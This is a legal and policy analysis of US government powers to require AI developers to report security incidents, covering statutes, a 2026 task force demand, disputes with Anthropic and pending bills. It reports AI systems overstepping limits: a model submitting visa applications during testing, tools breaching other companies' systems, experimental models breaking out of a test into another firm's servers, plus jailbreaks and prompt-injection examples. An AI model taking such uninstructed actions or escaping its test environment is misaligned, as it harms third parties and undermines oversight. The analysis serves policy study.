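The government can also put a reporting duty in a contract. It then relies mainly on the company's consent, so it does not have to show that a statute lets it compel a response. Defense contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect sensitive military information. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers of large language models for basic documentation, such as a model card, which describes how a model works and its limits.

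The government could require reporting in exchange for contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A clause requiring those companies to report security failures in the models they supply would be easy to defend, because any buyer might want to know that a product has become unsafe. A company that lied in such a report could face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

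A reporting clause is harder to justify the less it relates to what the government is buying. A duty to report accidents with the model the Pentagon uses is part of the purchase, but a duty to report on every model the company is developing, including those it will never sell to the government, looks more like regulation. It would face the objection that defeated the contractor vaccine mandate in several courts. The government could reply that an experimental model may become a military product within a year. That argument is persuasive for models closely related to the one the Pentagon uses, but less so for everything else the company is developing.

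Consent is also the main weakness of contract terms, because a developer with enough private customers can decline the contract and keep its test results to itself. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, which suggests that they valued the relationship but would lose little revenue without it. Contract terms can therefore cover the companies that most want to work with the government, but not a developer that distrusts it and refuses to sign.

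### How the laws compare

The table includes duties that the government has proposed but not put into force.

| Law | Who can be made to report | What they report | How often | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | People and companies involved in foreign-linked transactions, such as cloud providers | Foreign customers and their training of large models | Within 15 days under the 2024 proposal | Needs a declared emergency and a foreign interest |
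| Export Control Reform Act | American and foreign persons; under the 2026 rule, mainly chip suppliers | Shipments, recipients and computing power | Monthly under the 2026 rule | Information must be necessary for export control |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Most for-profit companies | Business conduct and practices, including some safety tests | Annually or by special order | Doubtful for national security inquiries with no link to consumers or competition |
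| Communications Act | Mainly communications carriers | Their services, finances and network outages | Annually, or soon after an outage | AI developers are generally not carriers |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organizations that CISA's final rule covers | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | No known final rule; does not cover safety tests |
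| 10 U.S.C. 4818 | Any person | Information for certain defense industry programs | No set schedule | Must serve one of those programs |
| Federal contracts | Companies that accept the terms | What the contract specifies | As the contract provides | Companies can decline, and the terms need a link to the purchase |

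## Is the White House's October 2026 incident-reporting demand legally binding?

The demand is almost certainly not legally binding. On 9 October 2026, the leaders of a White House task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose" security incidents and that this was "not optional". Their statement, made to a news outlet, cited no statute and set no penalty. Ignoring it would not by itself have broken any known law, though it might have given the government a reason to use its other powers.

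### The June order asked for cooperation

The administration had taken a different approach four months earlier, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order provides for early government access to powerful AI models but lets developers decline. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), alarm had spread in Washington after Anthropic said in April that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

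Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes the 30 days as coming before public release, which could be considerably later.

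Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This provision does not mention reporting and applies only to section 3, so it does not promise developers that they will never have to report anything. Under section 5, agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and no one has a right to enforce the order in court. A developer therefore could not defeat a later requirement just by citing section 3(c). The June order neither supports the October demand nor rules it out.

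The White House wanted to avoid appearing to regulate AI. King & Spalding quote a social media post in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### Was an earlier draft mandatory?

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but he called off the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The leaked draft, reproduced in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers voluntarily provide access for up to 90 days. It already contained the sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement. The sources quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* also described a voluntary program. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* refers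 to "90-day mandatory testing" in the draft, which the leaked text contradicts.

There may have been a mandatory version before that. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an early, unsigned draft that would have made government vetting compulsory, though no text of it has surfaced. Officials were considering compulsory measures that spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that one plan would have required the Pentagon to test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that did not require government approval.

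Some people involved in the final negotiations still wanted a mandatory framework, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who remained an adviser, secured a voluntary one and the shorter testing period. Gizmodo notes that he had reportedly warned Trump in May that a voluntary framework might someday become a mandatory review.

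### The accord and the task force

By early August the White House had an outline of the voluntary framework to show the leading developers. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems. The framework included a plan for testing models but, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model caused before its release.

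On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on outside audits and controls for the most capable models. Trump called it "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

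The accord could still matter in court. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. If a developer's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital might cite the accord in a negligence suit as evidence of what a careful developer does.

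Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025. The task force's job is to coordinate policy and recommend how the government should oversee AI. Trump is not known to have given it power to issue regulations, and he could not give it power over private companies that he did not have himself.

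### What the statement demanded

The demand followed a disclosure by Anthropic, which told the State Department on 8 October that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May. A department official said that none were processed and that no agency systems were compromised (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). On 9 October, in its statement to Axios, the task force described disclosing and fixing such incidents as a national security obligation.

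The statement is much weaker in law than the survey that the Commerce Department sent to AI companies in January 2024.

| | Commerce survey, January 2024 | Task force statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act and existing survey regulations | None named |
| Who had to respond | Companies that BIS had identified | All AI companies |
| What they had to provide | Answers to written questions | Notice of security incidents, and a remedy |
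| Deadline | 30 days, according to Reuters | Immediately |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for willful refusal | None named |

The White House made the demand in a press statement, not in an executive order, a regulation or a subpoena. Even an executive order would have needed statutory authority to bind a private company. No legal text is known to have followed the statement, though officials sometimes announce a rule this way and publish the text later.

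The best candidate for a statutory basis is probably section 705 of the DPA, which was in force in October. The government could argue that a public demand falls under the words "or otherwise" in that section. But the task force did not claim to be using section 705, and it is not known to have first defined the scope and purpose of an inquiry, as the section requires. It would also be difficult to explain what a batch of unwanted visa applications reveals about the defense industry's capacity. A break-in at a military supplier would be easier to connect to the Act.

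Calling the reporting duty a matter of national security does not make up for the lack of statutory authority, since President Truman lost in *Youngstown* despite a war and an impending steel strike.

Officials cannot fine or prosecute a company for violating a duty that no law imposes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The leaders did not explain what they would do about either.

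Unlike the 2023 order, the October demand had no computing-power threshold. According to Arnold & Porter, the administration's term "super intelligence" currently has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the demand, read literally, would apply to a company that makes a spam filter. The task force presumably meant the large laboratories, but the wording does not make that clear. It also does not specify how serious an incident must be, or whether "immediately" means within an hour or after an investigation. If the government tried to impose a penalty, a court would probably find that companies had not received fair notice of what they had to do.

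The Paperwork Reduction Act would be another obstacle. It covers the Executive Office of the President as well as ordinary agencies, and it applies to requests for information even when answering is voluntary. A standing demand would probably need approval from the White House budget office, and no approval is known. The Act exempts some intelligence activities, so the government might rely on Clayton's role as intelligence director, but that argument would be weak for a demand addressed to the whole industry.

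No official or outside lawyer is known to have published a statutory defense of the demand. The administration's argument seems to be practical. Clayton told a television interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That view has considerable merit, but responsibility for damage does not by itself create a duty to notify the government.

### "Voluntary" practices a week later

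The government's conduct suggests that it did not consider the matter settled. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and began a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. Stan reports that Michael will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

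On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten practices for developers that train or test AI agents, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". The agencies call all ten voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a statement a week earlier that reporting was not optional.

Unlike the task force's statement, the document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies distinguish these incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. Examples include unauthorized financial transactions and communications with outsiders, so Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify.

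The definition excludes actions that result from a hostile instruction. If a criminal hid text on a web page that tricked an agent into stealing files, the agencies would treat the theft as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls this the critical qualifier, because an incident counts only if the agent itself departed from its task. That boundary makes sense for engineers studying a model's behavior, but it would be a poor one for a mandatory reporting system, since the government would also want to know about the stolen files.

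The 2022 law on cyber incidents might not require a report from a developer whose agent breaks into another company's servers. The October practices call for such a report, and the definition could help close the gap, but the developer could lawfully decline to follow the practices. The final rule under the 2022 law, which would be binding, had reached the White House budget office for review by 1 October, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

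On 17 October Clayton said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to know that "we're requiring frontier labs and other participants" to address harms. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still "considering mandatory reporting requirements", which suggests that the 9 October statement had not already created one.

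### The November request for leniency

On 12 November the task force met again and urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report cyber incidents. The limits would apply for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to Eastland (2026) in the Bloomberg article *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. She described this as an incentive for AI companies and a turnaround from the threats of October.

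Other accounts identify different beneficiaries of the liability relief. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the idea is to reassure operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, that they can report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise describes limits on liability for companies affected by AI-driven attacks.

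The relief was therefore probably meant mainly for victims, not for the developers whose models cause the damage. If so, it was less of a reversal than Eastland suggests, because the government can be lenient with a hacked hospital and still be strict with the company whose agent hacked it. However, her source, an unnamed official, may have described a broader plan, and an AI developer can also be a victim, for instance if intruders steal its model weights.

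The task force's request to agencies has little more legal force than the October demand. According to Newsroom America, the task force "urged" agencies to give flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. An agency could decline or later change its mind. The request would not bind state regulators or customers who wanted to sue. Congress could offer firmer protection, as it did for some information sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law was due to expire in December, according to CNA.

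At the same meeting, Michael discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Newsroom America reported that the task force wanted clearer, less duplicative reporting requirements. As of the end of November, no published standard, order or regulation is known to have made the October demand legally binding.

### Why a company might obey anyway

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, discovers that one of its agents has copied files from a supplier's server. Even if its lawyers conclude that the October statement does not bind the company, they might advise it to tell the government.

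Larkspur may want federal contracts, and officials may prefer a supplier that keeps them informed, even if the contract has no reporting clause. Michael has particular influence because he is designing the reporting process while holding a senior job at one of the industry's most important customers.

Possible investigations give developers a stronger reason to comply. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Justice Department task force to organize criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will also be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department would use its legal tools as a deterrent and strengthen routine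 reporting on AI risks.

The department can enforce existing criminal laws, and the June order told the Attorney General to prioritize crimes such as computer hacking and wire fraud when the offender uses AI. Most hacking offenses require intent or knowledge, so a developer whose agent breaks into a system against instructions has a good defense. The defense would be weaker if the developer knew that its agent kept breaking into systems and let it continue. A prompt report would help show that the developer had not let it continue.

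Staying silent about an incident can also become a crime once an investigation is under way. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, concealed a 2016 data breach while the FTC was investigating the company's security. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, although he had no general duty to report every breach to the agency. AI companies facing the FTC inquiry confirmed in September have a similar reason to be careful about what they conceal.

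A company that knowingly makes a materially false statement in a report to a federal agency commits a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, even if the report was voluntary.

Publicity also puts pressure on developers to report. According to CNA, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A developer that expects an incident to become public anyway has little to gain from hiding it.

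### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers had also seen what could happen to a company that refused a government demand. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract, would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for "any lawful purpose". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree. Officials threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to compel it to cooperate if it did not. Michael was one of the Pentagon's main negotiators.

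Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since the government treated the company as a danger in one and its product as essential in the other. This is a good point, although the government could answer that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable.

The threat involved the priority-order power in Title I of the DPA, not the information power behind the 2023 reporting requirement. It is doubtful whether Title I lets the government make a company change its product or its terms of use. Commerce's priority-order regulations allow a company to reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a model without those restrictions. No court had to decide the question, because the Pentagon did not carry out this threat.

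It did carry out the other threat. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Tom's Hardware, the designation bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes with different routes for judicial review.

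On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. She found that officials had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. But in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. The litigation was still unresolved in early June.

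Lin's ruling offers AI companies some reassurance, but Anthropic needed an expensive lawsuit to win it, and it gave only partial protection. Anthropic could also point to its public argument for limits on how the military uses AI, and to evidence that officials resented that argument. A company that quietly failed to report an accident would have more trouble showing that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

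### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, government pressure directly caused Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins report for PBS that the administration "forced" Anthropic to disable its new model, and the company said it was complying with a national security order.

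Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* gives a timeline based on reporting by Axios. Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and told it to withdraw the models, citing a national security threat they did not describe. By 5:30 p.m. the Commerce Department had sent a letter imposing controls on where the models could be used and by whom. Anthropic then began to withdraw them. A person familiar with the matter said the company had already completed government testing and received approval to deploy Fable 5.

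The concern apparently came from Amazon, a competitor of Anthropic and an investor in it. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Amazon researchers had got one of Anthropic's models to describe restricted cyberattack methods, and Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary. By 18 June, Anthropic was drafting a shared risk framework with the White House to measure how serious such a failure is.

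The letter makes this episode legally different from the October demand. Limits on where a product goes and who may use it look like export controls, and BIS can inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular item or customer. If Commerce used that power, Anthropic faced a formal order backed by heavy penalties. It could have argued that customers who use a model over the internet do not receive an exported item, much as critics later objected to BIS's rule on remote access to chips. But it would have had to do so within hours, against an agency whose export decisions are largely exempt from court review.

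The suspension also shows that section 3(c) of the June order gives developers little protection. The section disclaimed any permitting requirement under the order's framework, but another part of the government could still make a company withdraw a model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the precedent might lead foreign governments and companies to avoid depending on American AI. It could also lead developers to treat an informal request from Washington as a first warning.

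### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may ask companies to do things they have no power to order, and may criticize companies that refuse. The First Amendment limits both, as the Supreme Court restated in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

After a school shooting in Florida in February 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation, because a regulator may not threaten private companies in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

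Courts distinguish threats from persuasion by looking at the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. The October demand looks like a threat on most of these factors. The task force's leaders said that failures would "not be tolerated", and some of them hold positions with power over AI companies. Clayton's office does not regulate AI developers, but the FTC can investigate them and the Pentagon can decline to buy from them. The task force left the consequences vague, which may make a threat less clear but no less effective.

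Larkspur would still have a hard time winning under *Vullo*. The rule protects speech that officials want to punish or suppress, but the task force wanted companies to disclose facts about accidents, regardless of the companies' opinions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* that coercion does not always violate the First Amendment, and that a court must also ask how it affected someone's speech. Larkspur would have a strong claim if the Pentagon canceled a contract because the company had publicly called the reporting demand illegal, but a very weak one if the Pentagon did so because Larkspur had hidden a security failure in the product it was selling. In a case between these two, Larkspur could argue that officials were compelling it to speak, but courts often allow the government to require factual reports for a legitimate purpose.

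A case from the 1970s more closely resembles the complaint that officials are regulating by pressure. The chairman of the FCC pressed the television networks to keep early-evening programs suitable for families, and the industry adopted a "family viewing" policy. Writers and producers sued. In 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled that the FCC had violated both the First Amendment and the APA by using informal pressure to set a policy without following the required rulemaking procedure. An appeals court threw out the decision in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. The decision is not binding precedent, but its reasoning would help an AI company that could show it had reported only because officials threatened it.

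The remedies are also limited. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company could still ask a judge to order officials to stop, but it would need more than the October statement, since a company usually cannot sue over a demand it may lawfully ignore. A private warning tied to a particular contract or license would be better evidence, though a company that wants to keep the contract may prefer not to reveal the warning.

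### The lawsuit over secret rules

Informal arrangements are also hard for outsiders to examine. Axios reported in *Scoop* that the White House planned to keep its framework for testing AI models secret. Companies had received a draft and sent back changes, but those involved were essentially relying on memory. With an ordinary proposed rule, competitors, researchers and the public could have read the text and commented on it.

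In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the government's reviews of AI models, alleging that officials were running a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The phrase may be apt if companies believe they need the government's approval before a release, as the account of Fable 5's approval suggests. It would be an exaggeration if developers can skip the reviews without consequences. The records could help show which is true, for example if they include messages in which officials linked testing to contracts or export licenses.

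Like the earlier records suit over President Biden's order, this suit cannot settle whether such a reporting system is lawful. The Freedom of Information Act also does not cover the President's closest advisers in the White House. Agencies such as Commerce would have to search their own files, but conversations only among those advisers could remain secret.

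## How do doubts about legal authority shape federal AI oversight?

Doubts about legal authority have left federal AI reporting weak and easy to undo, but there is little evidence that they have stopped officials from trying to require it. No court is known to have struck down an AI reporting requirement. The 2024 rule probably failed because of an election, and President Trump seems to have chosen a voluntary approach in June 2026 because he and his advisers preferred one. Congress could settle most of the dispute by passing a law, and several pending bills would do that.

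### Have the courts blocked anything?

In 2024 a judge suspended the federal survey of cryptocurrency miners, faulting the agency's rushed procedure but not its authority to conduct the survey. No judge has similarly suspended a federal demand for AI reports.

The closest AI example is the December 2025 order that threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says that the administration's campaign against those laws had "stalled in the courts" by June. It describes a threat to sue from Colorado's attorney general and objections from the attorneys general of 22 other states and the District of Columbia. No ruling against the order is known, and a ruling on federal grants would do little to settle whether the president can require AI developers to report to the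 government.

President Trump revoked the 2023 requirement before a court could consider it, so the lack of rulings does not show that it was lawful. The 2026 tariff decision shows that the Supreme Court will strike down even a president's central policy if the statute does not support it.

### Have agencies held back for fear of a lawsuit?

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that included a catch-all category of safety information that the order had not listed. An agency that expected a lawsuit would probably have proposed a narrower rule.

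Two of BIS's choices look cautious, but each has another possible explanation. BIS sent its first demands under existing survey regulations, which were also the quickest way to meet the order's 90-day deadline. It defended the rule mainly by pointing to the needs of military suppliers, but studying the defense industry was already part of its work.

BIS took more than ten months to publish the proposed rule, which left little time before the 2024 election. That delay is enough to explain why BIS never finished the rule, whether or not it feared a lawsuit.

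Reporting rules can take years even when nobody doubts the agency's authority. In the 2022 law on cyber incidents, Congress expressly told CISA to require reports, but CISA still missed its deadline of October 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, said in June that four years after the law passed there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is the best evidence that legal doubt can delay an agency. BIS had supported a bill that would have expressly authorized such a rule, and it issued the rule only after the bill failed to pass. Politics may explain the timing better, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a scandal that broke on 29 October over Nvidia and a major customer, a data center company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to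 China. BIS announced its rule about two and a half weeks later.

BIS also faced less legal risk in that case because export rules are largely exempt from court review. Legal risk may therefore affect which statute an agency chooses more than whether it acts.

### Why was the June 2026 order voluntary?

A president who doubts his authority has a good reason to request cooperation instead of requiring it, because a request is hard to challenge in court. But the known history of the June order points to policy and lobbying as the reasons for its voluntary approach. The adviser David Sacks pushed for a voluntary framework, and the White House publicly rejected oversight of AI models. No known published account of the negotiations cites legal doubt as a reason, though government lawyers may have raised it privately.

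The administration's other actions also make legal caution an unlikely explanation. It had threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, and soon after the voluntary order it pressed the company to withdraw two models. President Biden had likewise accepted legal risk to get a result he wanted, basing his reporting requirement on the DPA although the Act did not mention AI.

In October 2026, the task force called incident reporting "not optional," and a week later federal agencies described the same practice as voluntary. Legal doubt might explain the discrepancy. Officials may have wanted to require reporting but found no statute that let them, or they may not have agreed on a policy.

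Companies can also be pressured into joining a voluntary program. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* calls it an open question how willingly the companies are cooperating, given the pressure the government had put on Anthropic. If officials lack clear authority to require something, they have a reason to rely on contracts, investigations and private warnings, which are harder for outsiders to see and for courts to review.

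### What a weak legal basis cannot provide

The government cannot fine a developer for failing to comply with a demand that has no legal basis, and the fine for failing to comply with a lawful demand under section 705 is probably at most $200,000. Suppose thieves copy the model weights of Larkspur, the imaginary developer, and Larkspur hides the theft for 30 days after a report was due. Under a bill with a maximum fine of $1 million a day, Larkspur could owe $30 million.

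The legal form of a reporting requirement affects how long it lasts. Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than 15 months. A final BIS rule would have been harder to remove, because the next administration would have had to repeal it through rulemaking and give reasons that a court could review, and a statute could have been repealed only by Congress.

However, a president who dislikes a statute can still enforce it weakly. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would address this by allowing lawsuits against developers by state attorneys general who have opted in to receive incident reports. That protection is incomplete because a state's lawsuit would pause if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation.

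A company that responds to a demand made outside section 705 cannot count on that section's confidentiality rule. The Freedom of Information Act has a general exemption for confidential business information, but the company would depend on the agency to claim the exemption and on a judge to accept it. The exemption also would not stop officials from using the report against the company. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to disclose as little as possible.

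### The bills in Congress

Congress could remove the main legal objection with a short law specifying who must report, what they must report and which agency receives the reports. Three bills from the summer of 2026 would do this in different ways.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the broadest of the three bills before the U.S. Congress. It would create a federal system of reports, audits and emergency orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

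Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026), which deals only with reports. He also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system.

| Bill | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and when | Maximum fine for not reporting |
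|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | Commerce, within 72 hours | $1 million a day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that Commerce designates | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Commerce, within 7 days | $2 million a day |
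| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from covered AI systems | Interference with a shutdown, concealment, loss of control, and major unintended harm | Homeland Security, within 15 days | $2 million a day |

The proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as the 2023 order but also counts later fine-tuning. Besides reporting incidents, developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and have had revenue above $50 million would normally send Commerce a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is close to the quarterly reporting that BIS proposed in 2024, but a statute would expressly require it.

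The bill is weaker on confidentiality. It exempts auditors' assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act but contains no similar exemption for incident reports. Commerce would have to limit access to incident reports to staff who need them, and would otherwise rely on the Act's general exemptions.

It would also limit the President's power. Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but no other official, including the President, could use other powers to restrict a model on that ground. A developer could sue over an unauthorized restriction. The limit might not have stopped the government from making Anthropic withdraw its models in June, because officials could have cited a less serious national security threat. It also applies only to restrictions on models, so a president could still demand reports under the DPA.

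The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would settle the hardest part of the argument over section 705 by requiring developers to report capabilities that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Of the information in dispute, this has the weakest connection to defense production. The bill would also require developers to report near misses, in which they avoided serious harm only by luck or because of someone else's conduct.

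In return, the bill gives companies the strongest protection of the three. The reports would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, nobody could use them as evidence against the developer that filed them, and no government could use them to regulate that developer. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm and punish a company for the underlying conduct if they learned of it independently. The likely drawback is that a regulator who reads about a dangerous practice might be unable to use the report to write a rule against it.

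Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill's text is dated 13 July, at least a week before OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The date counts against concerns, reported by Reason, that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction" to that single incident. The bill might not have required a report of the breach, because it excludes events during "structured testing" and applies to systems that a company makes available to others. The government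 could argue that the exclusion ends once a model leaves the test environment, but it would also have to show that the bill covered an experimental model.

Some critics of the 2023 order would still object even if the legal authority were clear. Adam Thierer, who testified against the order in 2024, also opposes the AI Kill Switch Act. He told Reason that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety". Because this objection is to the policy itself, Congress can answer it only by deciding that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

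The bills might not cover the October incident, in which a model submitted visa applications during testing. Anthropic's disclosure of the incident led to the task force's demand. The FRONTIER Act would have required the company to report the incident only if it was a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to circumvent safeguards or get unauthorized access to systems, but filling in a form that is open to the public might not count as either. The AI Kill Switch Act might exclude the incident because it happened during a test.

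A statute would settle whether the government can require reports, but companies and officials could still disagree about which incidents count. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement is enforceable only once someone has defined terms such as "critical safety incident".

### The redraft, the defense bill and a new proposal

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined AI package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). No vote is known to have followed. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

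Trahan is already reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits. Developers would also have to make disclosures about "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to develop newer AI largely without people. Trahan has not published a text, so the deadlines and fines are unknown.

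The annual defense bill for 2027 is another possible route, since Congress passes one every year. The AI provisions that lawmakers were circulating in November mostly concern chip exports. They draw partly on the Chip Security Act, which, as introduced in 2025, would have required exporters to report chips diverted to the wrong place or user. The defense bill has no known provision requiring developers to report on their models or accidents.

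In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal overlaps with Trahan's redraft and with Moran's bill, which would require a report when a model shows on its own that it can greatly speed up AI research.

A question about AI's role in AI development would fit section 705 better than most safety questions, because it concerns how an industry makes its products and how quickly it could make more. BIS could plausibly include it in an industrial survey now. A permanent duty to disclose this information would have a stronger legal basis if Congress passed a new law.

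### What AI companies and trade groups want

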